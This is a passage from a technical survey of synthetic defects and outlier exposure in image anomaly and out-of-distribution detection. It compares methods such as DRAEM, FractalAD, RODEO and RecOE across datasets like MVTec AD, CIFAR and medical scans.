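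The standard benchmark is MVTec AD, from the software company MVTec. It has 3,629 training images, all free of defects, and 1,725 test images, of which 1,258 show defects. Its 15 categories are ten kinds of object, such as screws and transistors, and five surfaces, such as leather and wood. Each defect comes with a map of the pixels it covers.

A scratched screw is the same kind of object as an undamaged one, and the scratch may cover only a small part of the image. Liznerski and colleagues found that random web photographs are of little use for training a detector to find such subtle defects, so researchers add artificial defects to images of undamaged products instead.

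### How DRAEM makes defects and learns to find them

Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj (2021), in *DRÆM*, built their artificial defects from DTD. Their method, usually written DRAEM, starts with Perlin noise, a smoothly varying random pattern that looks a little like clouds. A random threshold turns the pattern into a mask M, which is 1 inside some irregular blobs and 0 elsewhere. The program then picks a DTD photograph A, applies three random changes to properties such as brightness, colour or sharpness, and blends it into the product image I:

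I_a = (1 − M) × I + M × [(1 − β) × I + β × A].

The opacity β is a random number between 0.1 and 1, so many of the patches are faint. If a pixel has the value 0.6 in the product image and 0.2 in the texture, full opacity changes it to 0.2, while an opacity of 0.1 changes it only to 0.56.

Two networks train together on these images. One receives the altered image I_a and learns to restore the original I. The other receives both the altered and restored images and scores how likely each pixel is to belong to a defect, with M as the training target. At test time, DRAEM smooths the map of pixel scores and uses its highest value as the outlier score for the whole image.

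Zavrtanik and colleagues included the restoring network because a network trained only to mark patches tends to learn what the artificial patches look like, and then misses real defects. If the marking network can compare the image with a restored copy, it can learn how far a region departs from its normal appearance. They argue that the patches therefore don't need to resemble real defects, as long as they fall just outside the normal range.

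On MVTec AD, DRAEM reached an image AUROC of 98.0%, compared with 95.5% for the best earlier method. On DAGM, a dataset of textured surfaces with faint defects, it reached 99.0%, while three methods trained on real defects scored between 99.0% and 100%.

Zavrtanik and colleagues prefer pixel-level average precision to AUROC for measuring how well DRAEM locates defects. If a defect covers 1% of a 256 × 256 image, it occupies 655 pixels. A detector that marks all of them, along with 2% of the sound pixels, has an excellent position on the ROC curve, but it marks about 1,300 sound pixels, twice the number of defective ones. Average precision penalises these false positives heavily. DRAEM's average precision was 68.4%, against 55.0% for the best earlier method.

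### What the patches have to look like

Zavrtanik and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time.

| Version of DRAEM | Image AUROC | Pixel AUROC | Pixel average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (DTD textures, Perlin-noise shapes) | 98.0% | 97.3% | 68.4% |
| ImageNet photographs instead of DTD | 97.9% | 97.0% | 67.9% |
| Plain colours instead of DTD | 96.2% | 92.6% | 56.5% |
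| Rectangles instead of Perlin-noise shapes | 96.9% | 96.8% | 65.1% |
| No random opacity or changes to the textures | 97.4% | 94.5% | 64.3% |
| No restoring network | 93.9% | 92.7% | 62.5% |

Textures have no real advantage over photographs of objects here. A small patch of an ImageNet photograph probably shows fur or brickwork and rarely a whole object, so patches from the two sources may be much alike. Even plain colours beat the best earlier method at detecting defective images, though they were much worse for locating the defects.

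The shape of the patches matters somewhat, but removing the restoring network lowers image AUROC by 4.1 points, more than any change to the patches does. Fewer than ten texture photographs gave results close to those with all of DTD, because the random changes, shapes and opacities turn each photograph into many different patches.

DRAEM is weakest when part of a product is missing. Some defective transistors have a cut lead, which leaves plain background where the metal should be. The background looks normal because it appears in every training image, and DRAEM marked only a small area around the cut. Its AUROC on transistors was 93.1%, compared with 97.4% for an earlier method that models the normal features at each position in the image.

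### Fractal shapes without a texture collection

In *FractalAD*, Xia, Lv and colleagues (2023) replaced DTD images with fractals. They objected that DRAEM depends on an outside dataset and that its patches still look quite different from real defects. They chose fractals because a small change in a fractal's parameters can produce a completely different shape, so a program can generate an endless variety.

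The fractal supplies only the outline of the defect. The program cuts a piece from the product image, changes its colours, flips and rotates it, and sometimes adds noise. It then keeps only the part inside the fractal and pastes it elsewhere on the same product. The rotation is always between 15° and 75°, because a piece of woven fabric turned by about 90° could match its surroundings too well to count as a defect.

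A single network learns to mark the pasted areas. For objects, Xia and colleagues added two more networks, a "teacher" already trained on ImageNet and a "student" that learns to reproduce the teacher's features on defect-free products. Large differences between the teacher's and student's features suggest that a region is unfamiliar. Xia and colleagues left this pair out for surfaces, where it made detection worse.

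FractalAD reached an average image AUROC of 98.48% on MVTec AD, compared with 97.98% for DRAEM. Xia and colleagues also tested a version without the teacher and student. Its score fell from 99.25% to 97.65% on surfaces and from 93.98% to 90.22% on objects when they removed the fractal outlines but kept the pasted pieces.

The most useful comparison replaces the DTD patches in DRAEM with fractal defects and leaves its networks unchanged. Image AUROC rose from 97.98% to 98.51%, while pixel average precision fell from 68.9% to 66.9%, so the fractal defects are roughly as good as DTD patches. Neither is essential for high scores on this benchmark. In the same paper, PatchCore reached an image AUROC of 99.10% without artificial defects, by comparing each test image with stored features of sound products.

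Pasted patches can't imitate every defect. In one kind of faulty cable, two wires have swapped places. Each wire looks normal on its own, so Xia and colleagues needed the teacher and student networks to detect the fault.

### Texture patches against generated defects

Diffusion models can generate much more realistic scratches and dents. *ASBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such defects also train better detectors. It combined 12 methods of making defects with four detectors on five industrial datasets. The table gives image AUROC for five of the 12 methods, each paired with its best-scoring detector. DestSeg, like DRAEM, fills Perlin-noise shapes with DTD textures.

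| Source of defects | MVTec AD | BTAD | VisA | MPDD | MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAEM texture patches | 98.9% | 95.0% | 93.6% | 98.2% | 94.7% |
| DestSeg texture patches | 98.9% | 94.5% | 95.1% | 97.5% | 94.8% |
| Fractal shapes | 98.6% | 94.4% | 93.5% | 96.0% | 90.9% |
| AnomalyDiffusion | 98.0% | 94.8% | 88.1% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| RealNet (diffusion) | 98.2% | 92.4% | 86.0% | 94.0% | 91.9% |

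Texture patches are competitive with the defects generated by AnomalyDiffusion. AnomalyDiffusion does better on the metal parts in MPDD and the magnetic tiles in MTD, but scores seven points lower than DestSeg's patches on VisA, where images can show several objects at once.

AnomalyDiffusion also has the advantage of learning from real defects. It needs fine-tuning on a few of them and their masks, according to *DeltaDeno* (2025), which proposes another generator. In all five datasets only the test images contain defects, so AnomalyDiffusion's examples presumably came from there. RealNet is a fairer comparison because its diffusion model trains only on normal images, according to *Anomaly Detection by Effectively Leveraging Synthetic Images* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2025). RealNet scored below DRAEM's texture patches on all five datasets.

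Realism may be the wrong goal. *DeltaDeno* criticises DRAEM's patches for visible seams and mismatched lighting, but ASBench found no reliable link between six measures of image quality and detection performance. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because variety may matter even if realism doesn't. The Inception Score, which rewards varied images as well as convincing ones, correlated with AUROC at 0.60 on MVTec AD and 0.69 on VisA. With 12 methods, a correlation of 0.69 would normally count as significant, but the p-values printed for VisA are identical to those for BTAD, which must be a mistake.

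Texture patches and generated defects can also work together. Kang and colleagues trained the same detector on nine object categories from MVTec AD, using DRAEM's patches, 300 defects generated by an image-editing model, or both.

| Training data | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Texture patches | 96.6% |
| Generated defects | 87.2% |
| Both, mixed together | 96.5% |
| Generated defects, then texture patches | 77.4% |
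| Texture patches, then generated defects | 98.7% |

Generated defects alone may have scored low because there were far fewer of them than texture patches. It's also unclear how much of the 2.1-point gain in the last row came from the generated defects, because Kang and colleagues didn't test a detector trained for the same extra time on more patches.

Recent work still draws on DRAEM's method for simulating defects, for example *Collaborative Reconstruction and Repair for Multi-class Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025). Scores on MVTec AD are close to 99%, so the benchmark no longer clearly separates good methods. MVTec has published a harder successor, MVTec AD 2, whose test images include lighting conditions that may not occur in training.

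### A test on worn containers

In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) tested artificial defects on photographs of reusable containers from a real working environment. Even containers without defects show wear and discolouration, which makes defects harder to detect.

The detectors DRAEM, DSR and SuperSimpleNet reached AUROCs of 87% to 90% with masks made from Perlin noise. Only DRAEM fills the masks with textures. DSR and SuperSimpleNet alter the network's internal features inside the mask, so good results don't depend on textures. Wahyudi and colleagues also replaced the Perlin noise in DRAEM and SuperSimpleNet with nine other patterns, including checkerboards, and none made a reliable difference.

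More realistic masks didn't help either. Wahyudi and colleagues made masks that lay mostly on the container and covered 1–3% of the image, like the real defects. DRAEM's AUROC was about the same as before, while SuperSimpleNet's fell to 42% because the masks were too small for it.

A plain classifier did much worse with the same kind of training data. It takes features of the whole image from a fixed, pre-trained network and learns to separate sound containers from those with artificial defects. Its AUROC on real defects was 65% with DRAEM's patches and 70% with the more realistic version. Replacing the artificial defects with 10% of the real ones raised the AUROC to 88%.

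On the five MVTec AD surfaces, the same classifier had reached 99.5% with artificial defects alone. Wahyudi and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on the direction in which defects move an image's features. The angle between the directions for artificial and real defects would be 0° if both moved the features the same way, and 90° if the changes were unrelated. It was 42° for the MVTec AD surfaces and 73° for the containers, so a classifier that learned the direction of the artificial defects would miss many real ones on the containers.

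### Local patches and whole-image outliers

DRAEM takes its patches from the same collection as the texture outliers in the earlier OOD experiments, but it adds them to parts of ID images and trains the network to locate the changed pixels. In outlier exposure, the texture fills the whole image, and the network only has to reject that image.

Global cues such as resolution, compression or overall colour can be enough to classify a whole image, but not to locate a patch within it. Suppose a patch covers 10% of an image and the network trains with unweighted cross-entropy on each pixel. If it recognises that the image contains a patch but not where, its best prediction is a 0.10 probability that each pixel belongs to the patch, for an average loss of 0.33. To lower that loss, it has to find the region that doesn't match the rest of the image.

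Local patches don't completely prevent shortcuts. A network could detect the patches by their hard edges or by material that never occurs in the product, and the drop in DRAEM's performance without the restoring network suggests that this partly happens. FractalAD makes the second shortcut harder because its patches consist of the product's own surface. The same piece of wood grain can be normal in one place and a defect in another, so the network has to use the surrounding area to distinguish them.

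Success with local patches is weak evidence that textures work as whole-image outliers. DRAEM needs fewer than ten textures, but its training images also show the defect-free parts of the product around the patches. Ten complete texture photographs would give an OOD detector far less to learn from. DTD and ImageNet perform equally well as sources of patches, but they may not perform equally well as sets of whole-image outliers, because a patch leaves out most of the objects that make ImageNet photographs different from textures.

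Success at detecting whole-image outliers is weak evidence that a method will detect local defects, and the reverse is also true. A CIFAR-10 detector that rejects whole photographs of bark or fabric may still miss a scratch that covers 1% of a familiar object. Training a detector to find misplaced patches may be of little use for recognizing a photograph of an unfamiliar animal as an outlier, because every region of the photograph may fit its surroundings.

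## The same outlier source across different in-distribution datasets

Most of the outlier sets described so far were tested mainly with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID data. Someone building a detector for brain scans or machine parts needs to know whether the same outliers would work with that data. A few studies have kept the outlier source fixed and changed the ID data, and the same source often ranged from very useful to useless or even harmful.

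### Seven outlier sources on nine datasets

*RODEO* makes the broadest comparison, training anomaly detectors on nine ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, the industrial benchmark MVTec AD and four medical datasets. The medical datasets contain head CT scans, brain MRI scans (Brain-MRI and Tumor Detection) and chest X-rays (Covid19). For datasets with many classes, each class in turn served as the normal data.

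The two simplest of the seven outlier sources were Gaussian noise and ordinary ImageNet photographs. A third blended each ImageNet photograph with an ID image. A fourth was a diffusion model trained on the ID images and stopped early, so its pictures looked like flawed copies of them. The other three were Stable Diffusion with text prompts alone, Dream-OOD, and RODEO's own method, which makes new outliers for each ID dataset.

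The table gives AUROC in percent on unaltered test images. The averages in the last row are calculated from the paper's figures.

| ID dataset | Noise | ImageNet | ImageNet blended with ID | Early-stopped generator | Prompts only | Dream-OOD | Adapted outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.4 | 87.3 | 59.4 | 29.5 | 62.4 | 58.2 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6 | 79.6 | 56.1 | 23.0 | 54.8 | 50.3 | 79.6 |
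| MNIST | 60.1 | 90.0 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 84.3 | 80.5 | 99.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62.7 | 93.0 | 74.2 | 52.2 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 95.6 |
| MVTec AD | 41.9 | 64.6 | 58.5 | 43.5 | 54.9 | 55.0 | 61.5 |
| Head-CT | 59.0 | 61.8 | 54.4 | 63.7 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 87.3 |
| Brain-MRI | 45.3 | 69.3 | 57.3 | 65.2 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 76.3 |
| Tumor Detection | 51.7 | 71.8 | 76.4 | 65.2 | 45.8 | 42.7 | 89.0 |
| Covid19 | 40.7 | 62.7 | 69.2 | 42.7 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 79.6 |
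| Average | 53.4 | 75.6 | 62.8 | 51.2 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 84.0 |

On the CIFAR datasets, ImageNet photographs work as well as outliers made specially for the task. On the four medical datasets, the photographs average 66%, compared with 83% for the specially made outliers.

In the paper's results, Deep SVDD, which uses no outliers, averages 67% on the four medical datasets, about the same as the detectors trained with ImageNet photographs. This suggests that the photographs may have helped the medical detectors very little. On CIFAR-10, where Deep SVDD reaches only 64.8%, the photographs are clearly useful.

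Noise is a poor source of outliers for every dataset, and detectors trained with it average 49% on the medical datasets, no better than guessing. The networks probably learned to recognise the noise itself, as they seem to have done with noisy copies of ID images.

The ranking of the other sources changes with the ID data. Compared with plain ImageNet photographs, blending the photographs with ID images lowers AUROC by 28 points on CIFAR-10 but raises it by 6.5 points on Covid19. Stable Diffusion prompts work better than ImageNet photographs on head CT scans and far worse on chest X-rays. A developer who chose an outlier source by its CIFAR-10 result would have no reason to try either alternative on medical images.

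Several scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, such as the early-stopped generator's 29.5% on CIFAR-10. Its images resemble the normal class, so the network may have learned to detect small generator errors, which real photographs of other classes don't contain. However, that would better explain a score near 50% than one as low as 29.5%.

A shorter comparison in the same paper also includes GOE, which samples a pre-trained GAN outside its usual range. GOE averages 64.2% on six of the datasets, compared with 76.6% for ImageNet photographs and 85.1% for the adapted outliers. GOE's Fashion-MNIST results are identical to those for Stable Diffusion prompts, both with and without an attack on the detector, so one pair may be a copying error.

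### Turning ID images into outliers

RODEO starts with the name of the in-distribution class, such as "screw". It uses Word2Vec, a model that represents words as vectors, to find the 1,000 nearest words, which include "nail". It then removes words too close in meaning to the class name, using CLIP's text vectors and a threshold equal to the average distance between ImageNet class names. From the remaining words, it picks some, favouring those most similar to the class. It also adds phrases for damaged versions of the object, such as "a photo of a broken screw".

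Next, RODEO adds noise to an ID image. A diffusion model then removes the noise, and at each step CLIP steers the image towards the chosen word or phrase. The full process has 1,000 steps, but RODEO starts from a random point between 300 and 600 steps before the end. The earlier it starts, the more the image changes. If the original image shows a screw, the result might be a nail with the same lighting and background.

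Finally, CLIP measures the similarity between each generated picture and the ID class name. The threshold is the average similarity between ImageNet photographs and the names of classes they don't belong to. The program discards any picture whose similarity is above the threshold, because it may still show the ID class. The remaining pictures form one extra class in an ordinary classifier, whose output for that class is the outlier score.

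Each ID dataset therefore has its own set of adapted outliers. The results support reusing the procedure, but not any particular set of outliers. The procedure needs a meaningful class name and a generator that can redraw the ID images. Making 10,000 small outlier images or 1,000 large ones takes about an hour on one RTX 3090 graphics card.

The adapted outliers do worse than ImageNet photographs only on MVTec AD. This is surprising because the benchmark's defects resemble the scratches, holes, cracks and contamination named in the damage phrases. But real defects are often small, and the diffusion process redraws the entire image. DRAEM's local texture patches gave much better results on the same benchmark.

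### The effect of adversarial training

All the detectors in the table had adversarial training, which makes them harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary images. An attacker can change an image's pixels slightly to raise or lower its outlier score. RODEO therefore altered both the ID images and the outliers during training to make them as misleading as possible. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, each pixel could change by at most 8 for small images and 2 for large ones.

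With the adapted outliers and ordinary training, AUROC rises from 87.4% to 93.1% on CIFAR-10, from 87.3% to 96.1% on Head-CT and from 79.6% to 89.2% on Covid19. It falls by about a point on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The paper doesn't report these results for the other outlier sources, so the gap between ImageNet photographs and adapted outliers could be smaller or larger with ordinary training.

Adversarial training probably doesn't fully explain the weakness on medical images. *RODEO* includes results for the fine-tuned CLIP detector of Liznerski and colleagues, which is trained with outliers but without adversarial training. It reaches 99.6% on CIFAR-10 but 82.4% on Head-CT and 72.5% on Covid19.

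Users who aren't worried about attacks may do best on these scans with no outliers at all. Methods that compare images using features from a pre-trained network reach 98.5% on Head-CT, 99.9% on Brain-MRI, 97.4% on Tumor Detection and 91.0% on Covid19. The four figures don't all come from the same method, but each is higher than the best result with adapted outliers. Under attack, all four fall below 10%, while the adversarially trained RODEO detectors stay between 58% and 69%.

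RODEO's adapted outliers also have no clear advantage for multi-class OOD detection on CIFAR. ATD, an earlier method that trains adversarially with Tiny ImageNet as its outlier set, averages 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 93.2% and 88.1% for RODEO. With ordinary training, RODEO achieves an AUROC of 83.0% in separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. This is below the MSP baseline's near-OOD average in OpenOOD v1.5, although that average also includes Tiny ImageNet.

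In another test, RODEO replaced Tiny ImageNet with SVHN, MNIST or Gaussian noise in ATD and in ALOE, another adversarially trained detector, and changed nothing else. Both detectors became noticeably worse at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under adversarial attack. RODEO attributes this to the replacements being further from CIFAR-10, but SVHN and MNIST are also much less varied than Tiny ImageNet.

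### Photographs as outliers for textures and products

Liznerski and colleagues used one outlier source, ImageNet-22K, with four kinds of normal data. Their DTD experiment reverses the usual arrangement by using textures as the normal data and photographs of objects as the outliers. Each of the 47 texture categories is treated as normal in turn, and the detector has to flag the other 46.

The table gives average AUROC. Deep SVDD uses no outliers, while HSC and BCE are the hypersphere and binary classifiers described earlier.

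| Normal data | Deep SVDD | HSC with ImageNet-22K | BCE with ImageNet-22K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-30 | 61.1% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| CUB (birds) | 59.0% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 56.8% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| MVTec AD (products) | 64.0% | 70.1% | 66.1% |

The same photographs raise AUROC by more than 36 points on ordinary objects, 25 on birds, about 16 on textures (DTD) and between 2 and 6 on industrial products (MVTec AD). Liznerski and colleagues varied the number of outliers from one to the full collection and found little effect on DTD and even less on MVTec AD.

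The likely reason is the task. A detector with braided textures as its normal data can reject a photograph of a dog because it contains a dog, but this doesn't help it distinguish braided from woven surfaces. Similarly, training with random photographs as outliers does little to help a network detect a scratch on a screw. The DTD result therefore doesn't show that photographs would be poor outliers for a classifier of all 47 textures that has to reject pictures of objects, which is probably a much easier task.

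The average for MVTec AD hides a much larger gain on surfaces than on objects. Averaged over the separate results for each product, AUROC rises from 64.3% with Deep SVDD to 79.3% with HSC on the five surfaces, but only from 63.8% to 65.6% on the ten kinds of object. It rises from 63.7% to 95.3% for tiles and falls from 70.8% to 60.3% for zippers. Each product's result comes from only two training runs, and some differ widely between runs, so the figures for single products are unreliable.

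One possible explanation is that a defect in tile or leather changes the image's texture, and a network may learn to represent texture when it compares the surface with thousands of photographs. A bent transistor lead changes the object's shape but may leave its texture unchanged.

Pre-trained CLIP averages only 56.4% on MVTec AD without any training images. Fine-tuning it with ImageNet-22K outliers raises this to 76.2%, still well below the roughly 99% that PatchCore reaches without outliers.

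ImageNet photographs can still be useful for factory inspection, since DRAEM worked about as well with patches cut from them as with patches from DTD. For this kind of data, how a method uses the photographs matters far more than whether they show textures or objects.

### The effect of the outlier set on three ImageNet subsets

An outlier set can stop working after a smaller change in the ID data than this. In *On the Powerfulness of Textual Outlier Exposure for Visual OoD Detection*, Park, Mok and colleagues tested several outlier sets with classifiers for subsets of ImageNet. They trained only a linear classifier on features from CLIP's frozen image encoder, using the ordinary OE loss with λ = 0.5, and used the energy as the detection score.

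Their image outliers were DTD and 10,000 photographs each from Places, SUN (another collection of scenes) and iNaturalist. They also tried replacing each image set with the names of its categories, in phrases such as "a photo of bamboo forest", which reduced DTD to 47 short phrases. This is possible because a classifier that takes CLIP's image vectors as input can also take CLIP's text vectors.

ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 are small sets of classes chosen to resemble each other, and each served as the OOD test set for the other. *On the Powerfulness of Textual Outlier Exposure for Visual OoD Detection (Appendix)* (2023) adds results for ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-100, where DTD was the OOD test set and so was not an outlier set. The table gives FPR95 with ID images as positives.

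| Outlier source | ImageNet-10, images | ImageNet-10, text | ImageNet-20, images | ImageNet-20, text | ImageNet-100, images | ImageNet-100, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.70% | 10.70% | 21.49% | 21.49% | 28.56% | 28.56% |
| DTD | 3.90% | 9.10% | 29.80% | 19.60% | – | – |
| Places | 5.50% | 9.50% | 13.60% | 15.40% | 42.89% | 20.60% |
| SUN | 10.70% | 7.80% | 18.60% | 15.00% | 38.65% | 22.60% |
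| iNaturalist | 5.50% | 11.30% | 36.20% | 13.40% | 19.36% | 22.20% |
| Average with outliers | 6.40% | 9.43% | 24.55% | 15.85% | 33.63% | 21.80% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 12.5 | 1.1 |

The last two rows are calculated from the separate results, because some of the printed averages and standard deviations don't match them.

When ImageNet-10 is the ID dataset, textures are the best of the four image sets, cutting FPR95 from 10.70% without outliers to 3.90%. When ImageNet-10 and the OOD dataset swap roles, textures raise FPR95 from 21.49% without outliers to 29.80%. The reversal is milder in AUROC, which rises from 97.86% to 98.79% in the first case and falls from 96.27% to 95.96% in the second.

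In at least one of its tests, each image set fails to improve on the classifier trained without outliers. Photographs from iNaturalist are the worst outliers for ImageNet-20 and the best for ImageNet-100. Places and SUN help with ImageNet-20 but make detection clearly worse with ImageNet-100. A developer therefore couldn't safely choose an image set based on its results with another in-distribution dataset.

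Text is the safer choice in these experiments. FPR95 varies much less between the text sets than between the image sets, and 10 of the 11 text results are better than using no outliers, compared with 6 of the 11 image results. On ImageNet-10, however, images are better than text on average, and textures are better than any of the text sets.

The comparison doesn't completely isolate the difference between images and text, because the classifiers trained for 300 epochs with text and 25 with images to compensate for the much smaller number of phrases. The tests also cover only a linear classifier on fixed CLIP features. A whole network trained on outliers can learn new features to separate them from the ID data, so textures might be more or less useful in that setting.

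### Outliers written as text

Park and colleagues then generated text outliers for the full ImageNet-1K, using no outside collection of images or category names. They tried three kinds:

- Words that a text decoder produces from ID images. The program ranks the words by similarity to the images, keeps those from about 30th to 55th place and removes class names. For a warplane, the results include "army" and "airport".
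- Descriptions of each class by the language model GPT-3, without the name of the class. For a Siamese cat, they include "blue eyes" and "short fur".
- Captions that BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, writes for ID images. The program keeps the 15% whose vectors are furthest from the ID classes.

Captions worked best on average. The paper reports that FPR95 falls from 73.80% with ordinary OE trained on images to 58.21% with captions. The table gives the results for each OOD test set and includes the CLIP classifier trained without outliers.

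| OOD test set | OE with images | CLIP, no outliers | CLIP, captions as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 78.31% | 84.74% | 29.61% |
| SUN | 80.10% | 92.52% | 57.12% |
| Places | 70.41% | 99.21% | 66.82% |
| DTD | 66.38% | 99.01% | 79.29% |
| Average | 73.80% | 93.87% | 58.21% |

The detectors behind the fall from 73.80% to 58.21% differ in their network and pre-training as well as their outliers, so the fall can't show that text is better than images. Park and colleagues took the first figure from another paper, which used a convolutional network. The second comes from CLIP's ViT-B/16, a pre-trained transformer.

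With ImageNet-10 as the in-distribution dataset and ImageNet-20 as the OOD set, OE with images has an FPR95 of 93.20% in the main comparison, and text descriptions lower it to 3.60%. But in the earlier experiment with CLIP features, image outliers gave between 3.90% and 10.70% on the same pair of datasets. Most of the improvement of almost 90 points must therefore come from something other than replacing images with text, probably CLIP's pre-training.

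It is fairer to judge the captions by comparing the same CLIP classifier with and without them. They lower its average FPR95 by 35.7 points. This may still overstate their value, because the classifier is unusually poor without outliers, with an AUROC of 51.72% on average and 27.30% on DTD.

Text outliers also seem to be weak on textures. The captions lower FPR95 on DTD from 99.01% to 79.29%, but OE with images reaches 66.38%. Captions of ImageNet photographs mostly mention animals, objects and backgrounds, so they may teach a classifier little about images that contain only a surface. Dream-OOD was also weak on textures.

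Some captions describe ID images quite accurately, such as "a silver airplane" and "two dogs are playing with each other". ImageNet has classes for aircraft and many breeds of dog, so this overlap would count as contamination in an image collection. It didn't noticeably harm classification here, where accuracy was 76.00% with captions and 72.43% without outliers. Captions may be too vague to match any one class closely.

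### Outliers and ID data from one collection

In the experiments above, the outliers usually came from a different collection than the ID images, so a network could partly rely on differences in how the two collections were made. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed that difference in one experiment by using 100 ImageNet-1K classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers.

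They compared ordinary OE with RecOE, their own method, which looks for the main directions in which the network's features vary. It learns one set of directions for the ID data and another for the outliers. Each set spans a subspace, a flat region within the larger feature space. If the columns of U are the directions of a subspace, the best reconstruction of a feature vector z within it is UUᵀz, and the error is

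E(z) = ‖z − UUᵀz‖².

Before this step, RecOE scales each vector to length one and subtracts an average for the ID data or the outliers. Its detection score is the error in the outlier subspace minus the error in the ID subspace, and a low score marks an image as OOD.

Suppose features have three dimensions, the ID subspace is the first axis and the outlier subspace is the second. Ignoring the averages, a feature vector of (0.8, 0.6, 0) has an error of 0.36 in the ID subspace and 0.64 in the outlier subspace. Its score is the difference, 0.28, so it looks more like ID data. A vector of (0, 0, 1) has an error of 1 in both and a score of zero, although it resembles neither group. RecOE therefore depends directly on which outliers are used in training.

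The table shows how both methods perform with three combinations of ID data and outliers. ImageNet-21K is a version of the larger ImageNet collection. The last two rows use the same OOD test sets.

| ID data | Outlier set | OE, FPR95 | OE, AUROC | RecOE, FPR95 | RecOE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.76% | 97.53% | 4.36% | 98.68% |
| ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | 61.94% | 81.58% | 36.32% | 91.06% |
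| 100 ImageNet-1K classes | 800 other ImageNet-1K classes | 69.17% | 85.78% | 63.57% | 80.78% |

RecOE has better FPR95 and AUROC than OE in the first two rows. With outliers from the same collection as the ID data, its advantage in FPR95 shrinks to 5.6 points and its AUROC is 5 points lower than that of OE. Shen and colleagues take the result as evidence that RecOE doesn't depend entirely on a varied outlier set such as ImageNet-21K. That reading is generous, since RecOE loses most of its advantage without such a set.

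The full ImageNet-1K results add to the doubts about OE at that scale. OE improves on the MSP baseline, whose FPR95 is 75.23%, but Mahalanobis++ reaches 49.54% without using outliers or changing the network, even though its classifier is less accurate (68.72%, against 75.90% after OE). RecOE reaches an FPR95 of 36.32% with the same outliers as OE, so a better training method can make better use of them than ordinary OE does.

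Shen and colleagues don't report a result without outliers for the 100-class experiment, so it's unclear whether the 800 classes helped. They may not have, since OE slightly lowered far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 in OpenOOD v1.5. ReAct, which uses no outliers, also had a much lower FPR95 on ImageNet-100 than OE did in this experiment, though the classes and networks may differ.

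## Why some outlier sets transfer and others do not

ImageNet photographs work very well as training outliers for a CIFAR-10 detector but poorly for a brain-scan detector. Texture outliers help detectors flag house numbers and scenes, but rarely the objects most similar to the ID data. Researchers usually explain these differences by how much an outlier set covers, how varied it is, how close it lies to the ID data, or which cues a detector learns from it. They have seldom tested these explanations against each other. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) notes that methods take their outliers from different datasets and that little research explores how this choice affects detection.

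### What an ideal detector learns

Suppose a network sees equal numbers of ID images and outliers, and learns to predict the probability that an image is ID. Write p_in(x) for the density of the ID data at an image x, and p_out(x) for the density of the outliers. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that the best possible prediction is

r(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x)).

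If the ID data are cats and the outliers are textures, the formula gives a cat the value 1 and a piece of striped cloth the value 0. Dogs appear in neither set, so for them it gives 0/0. The training loss is the same whatever the network outputs for dogs, so that output depends on how the network generalises. If it mostly recognises cats by their fur, it will probably accept dogs too.

A broad outlier set that includes dogs fixes the ideal value at a dog to 0, even if dogs are rare among the outliers, because p_in is zero there and p_out is not. A broad set may also contain cats, but if 5% of the outliers are cats much like the ID ones, the ideal value at a cat only falls from 1 to 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 0.95. By this reasoning, covering dogs is worth a little contamination.

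Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend outliers drawn from a distribution that gives every possible image some probability. Uniform noise meets this requirement because its density is the same for every image. An ideal detector trained against it would therefore reject every image of a dog.

In practice, no sample of uniform noise looks like a dog. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and the chance that random values all fall within 0.1 of those in a given photograph is at most 0.2³⁰⁷², or about 1 in 10²¹⁴⁷. Transfer therefore depends on what the outliers seen in training actually cover. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that a network may approach the ideal solution infinitely slowly, and they doubt that learning to separate photographs from uniform noise helps much with detecting photographs of other classes.

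### Broad coverage with a loophole

The same paper includes a good test of coverage. Bitterwolf and colleagues took their outliers from OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs, and trained a network solely to separate them from CIFAR images. They compared this binary detector with a plain classifier and with OE. The table gives FPR95 with ID images as positives, so a detector that scores images at random would get 95%.

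| OOD test set | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, binary | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, binary | CIFAR-100, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages (source of the outliers) | 63.71% | 0.00% | 3.46% | 80.80% | 0.02% | 1.28% |
| SVHN | 47.87% | 6.21% | 9.58% | 75.50% | 14.28% | 47.36% |
| LSUN classrooms | 50.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 78.33% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Smoothed noise | 65.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 70.98% | 0.00% | 0.08% |
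| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.44% | 65.77% | 42.33% | 77.43% | 84.22% | 77.42% |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 60.43% | 83.79% | 54.05% | 80.55% | 96.50% | 84.64% |

The binary detector rejects almost every new OpenImages photograph, but when the ID data are CIFAR-100, it does no better than chance at detecting CIFAR-10 images. OpenImages includes many animals and vehicles, so a lack of suitable objects among the outliers can't easily explain this failure.

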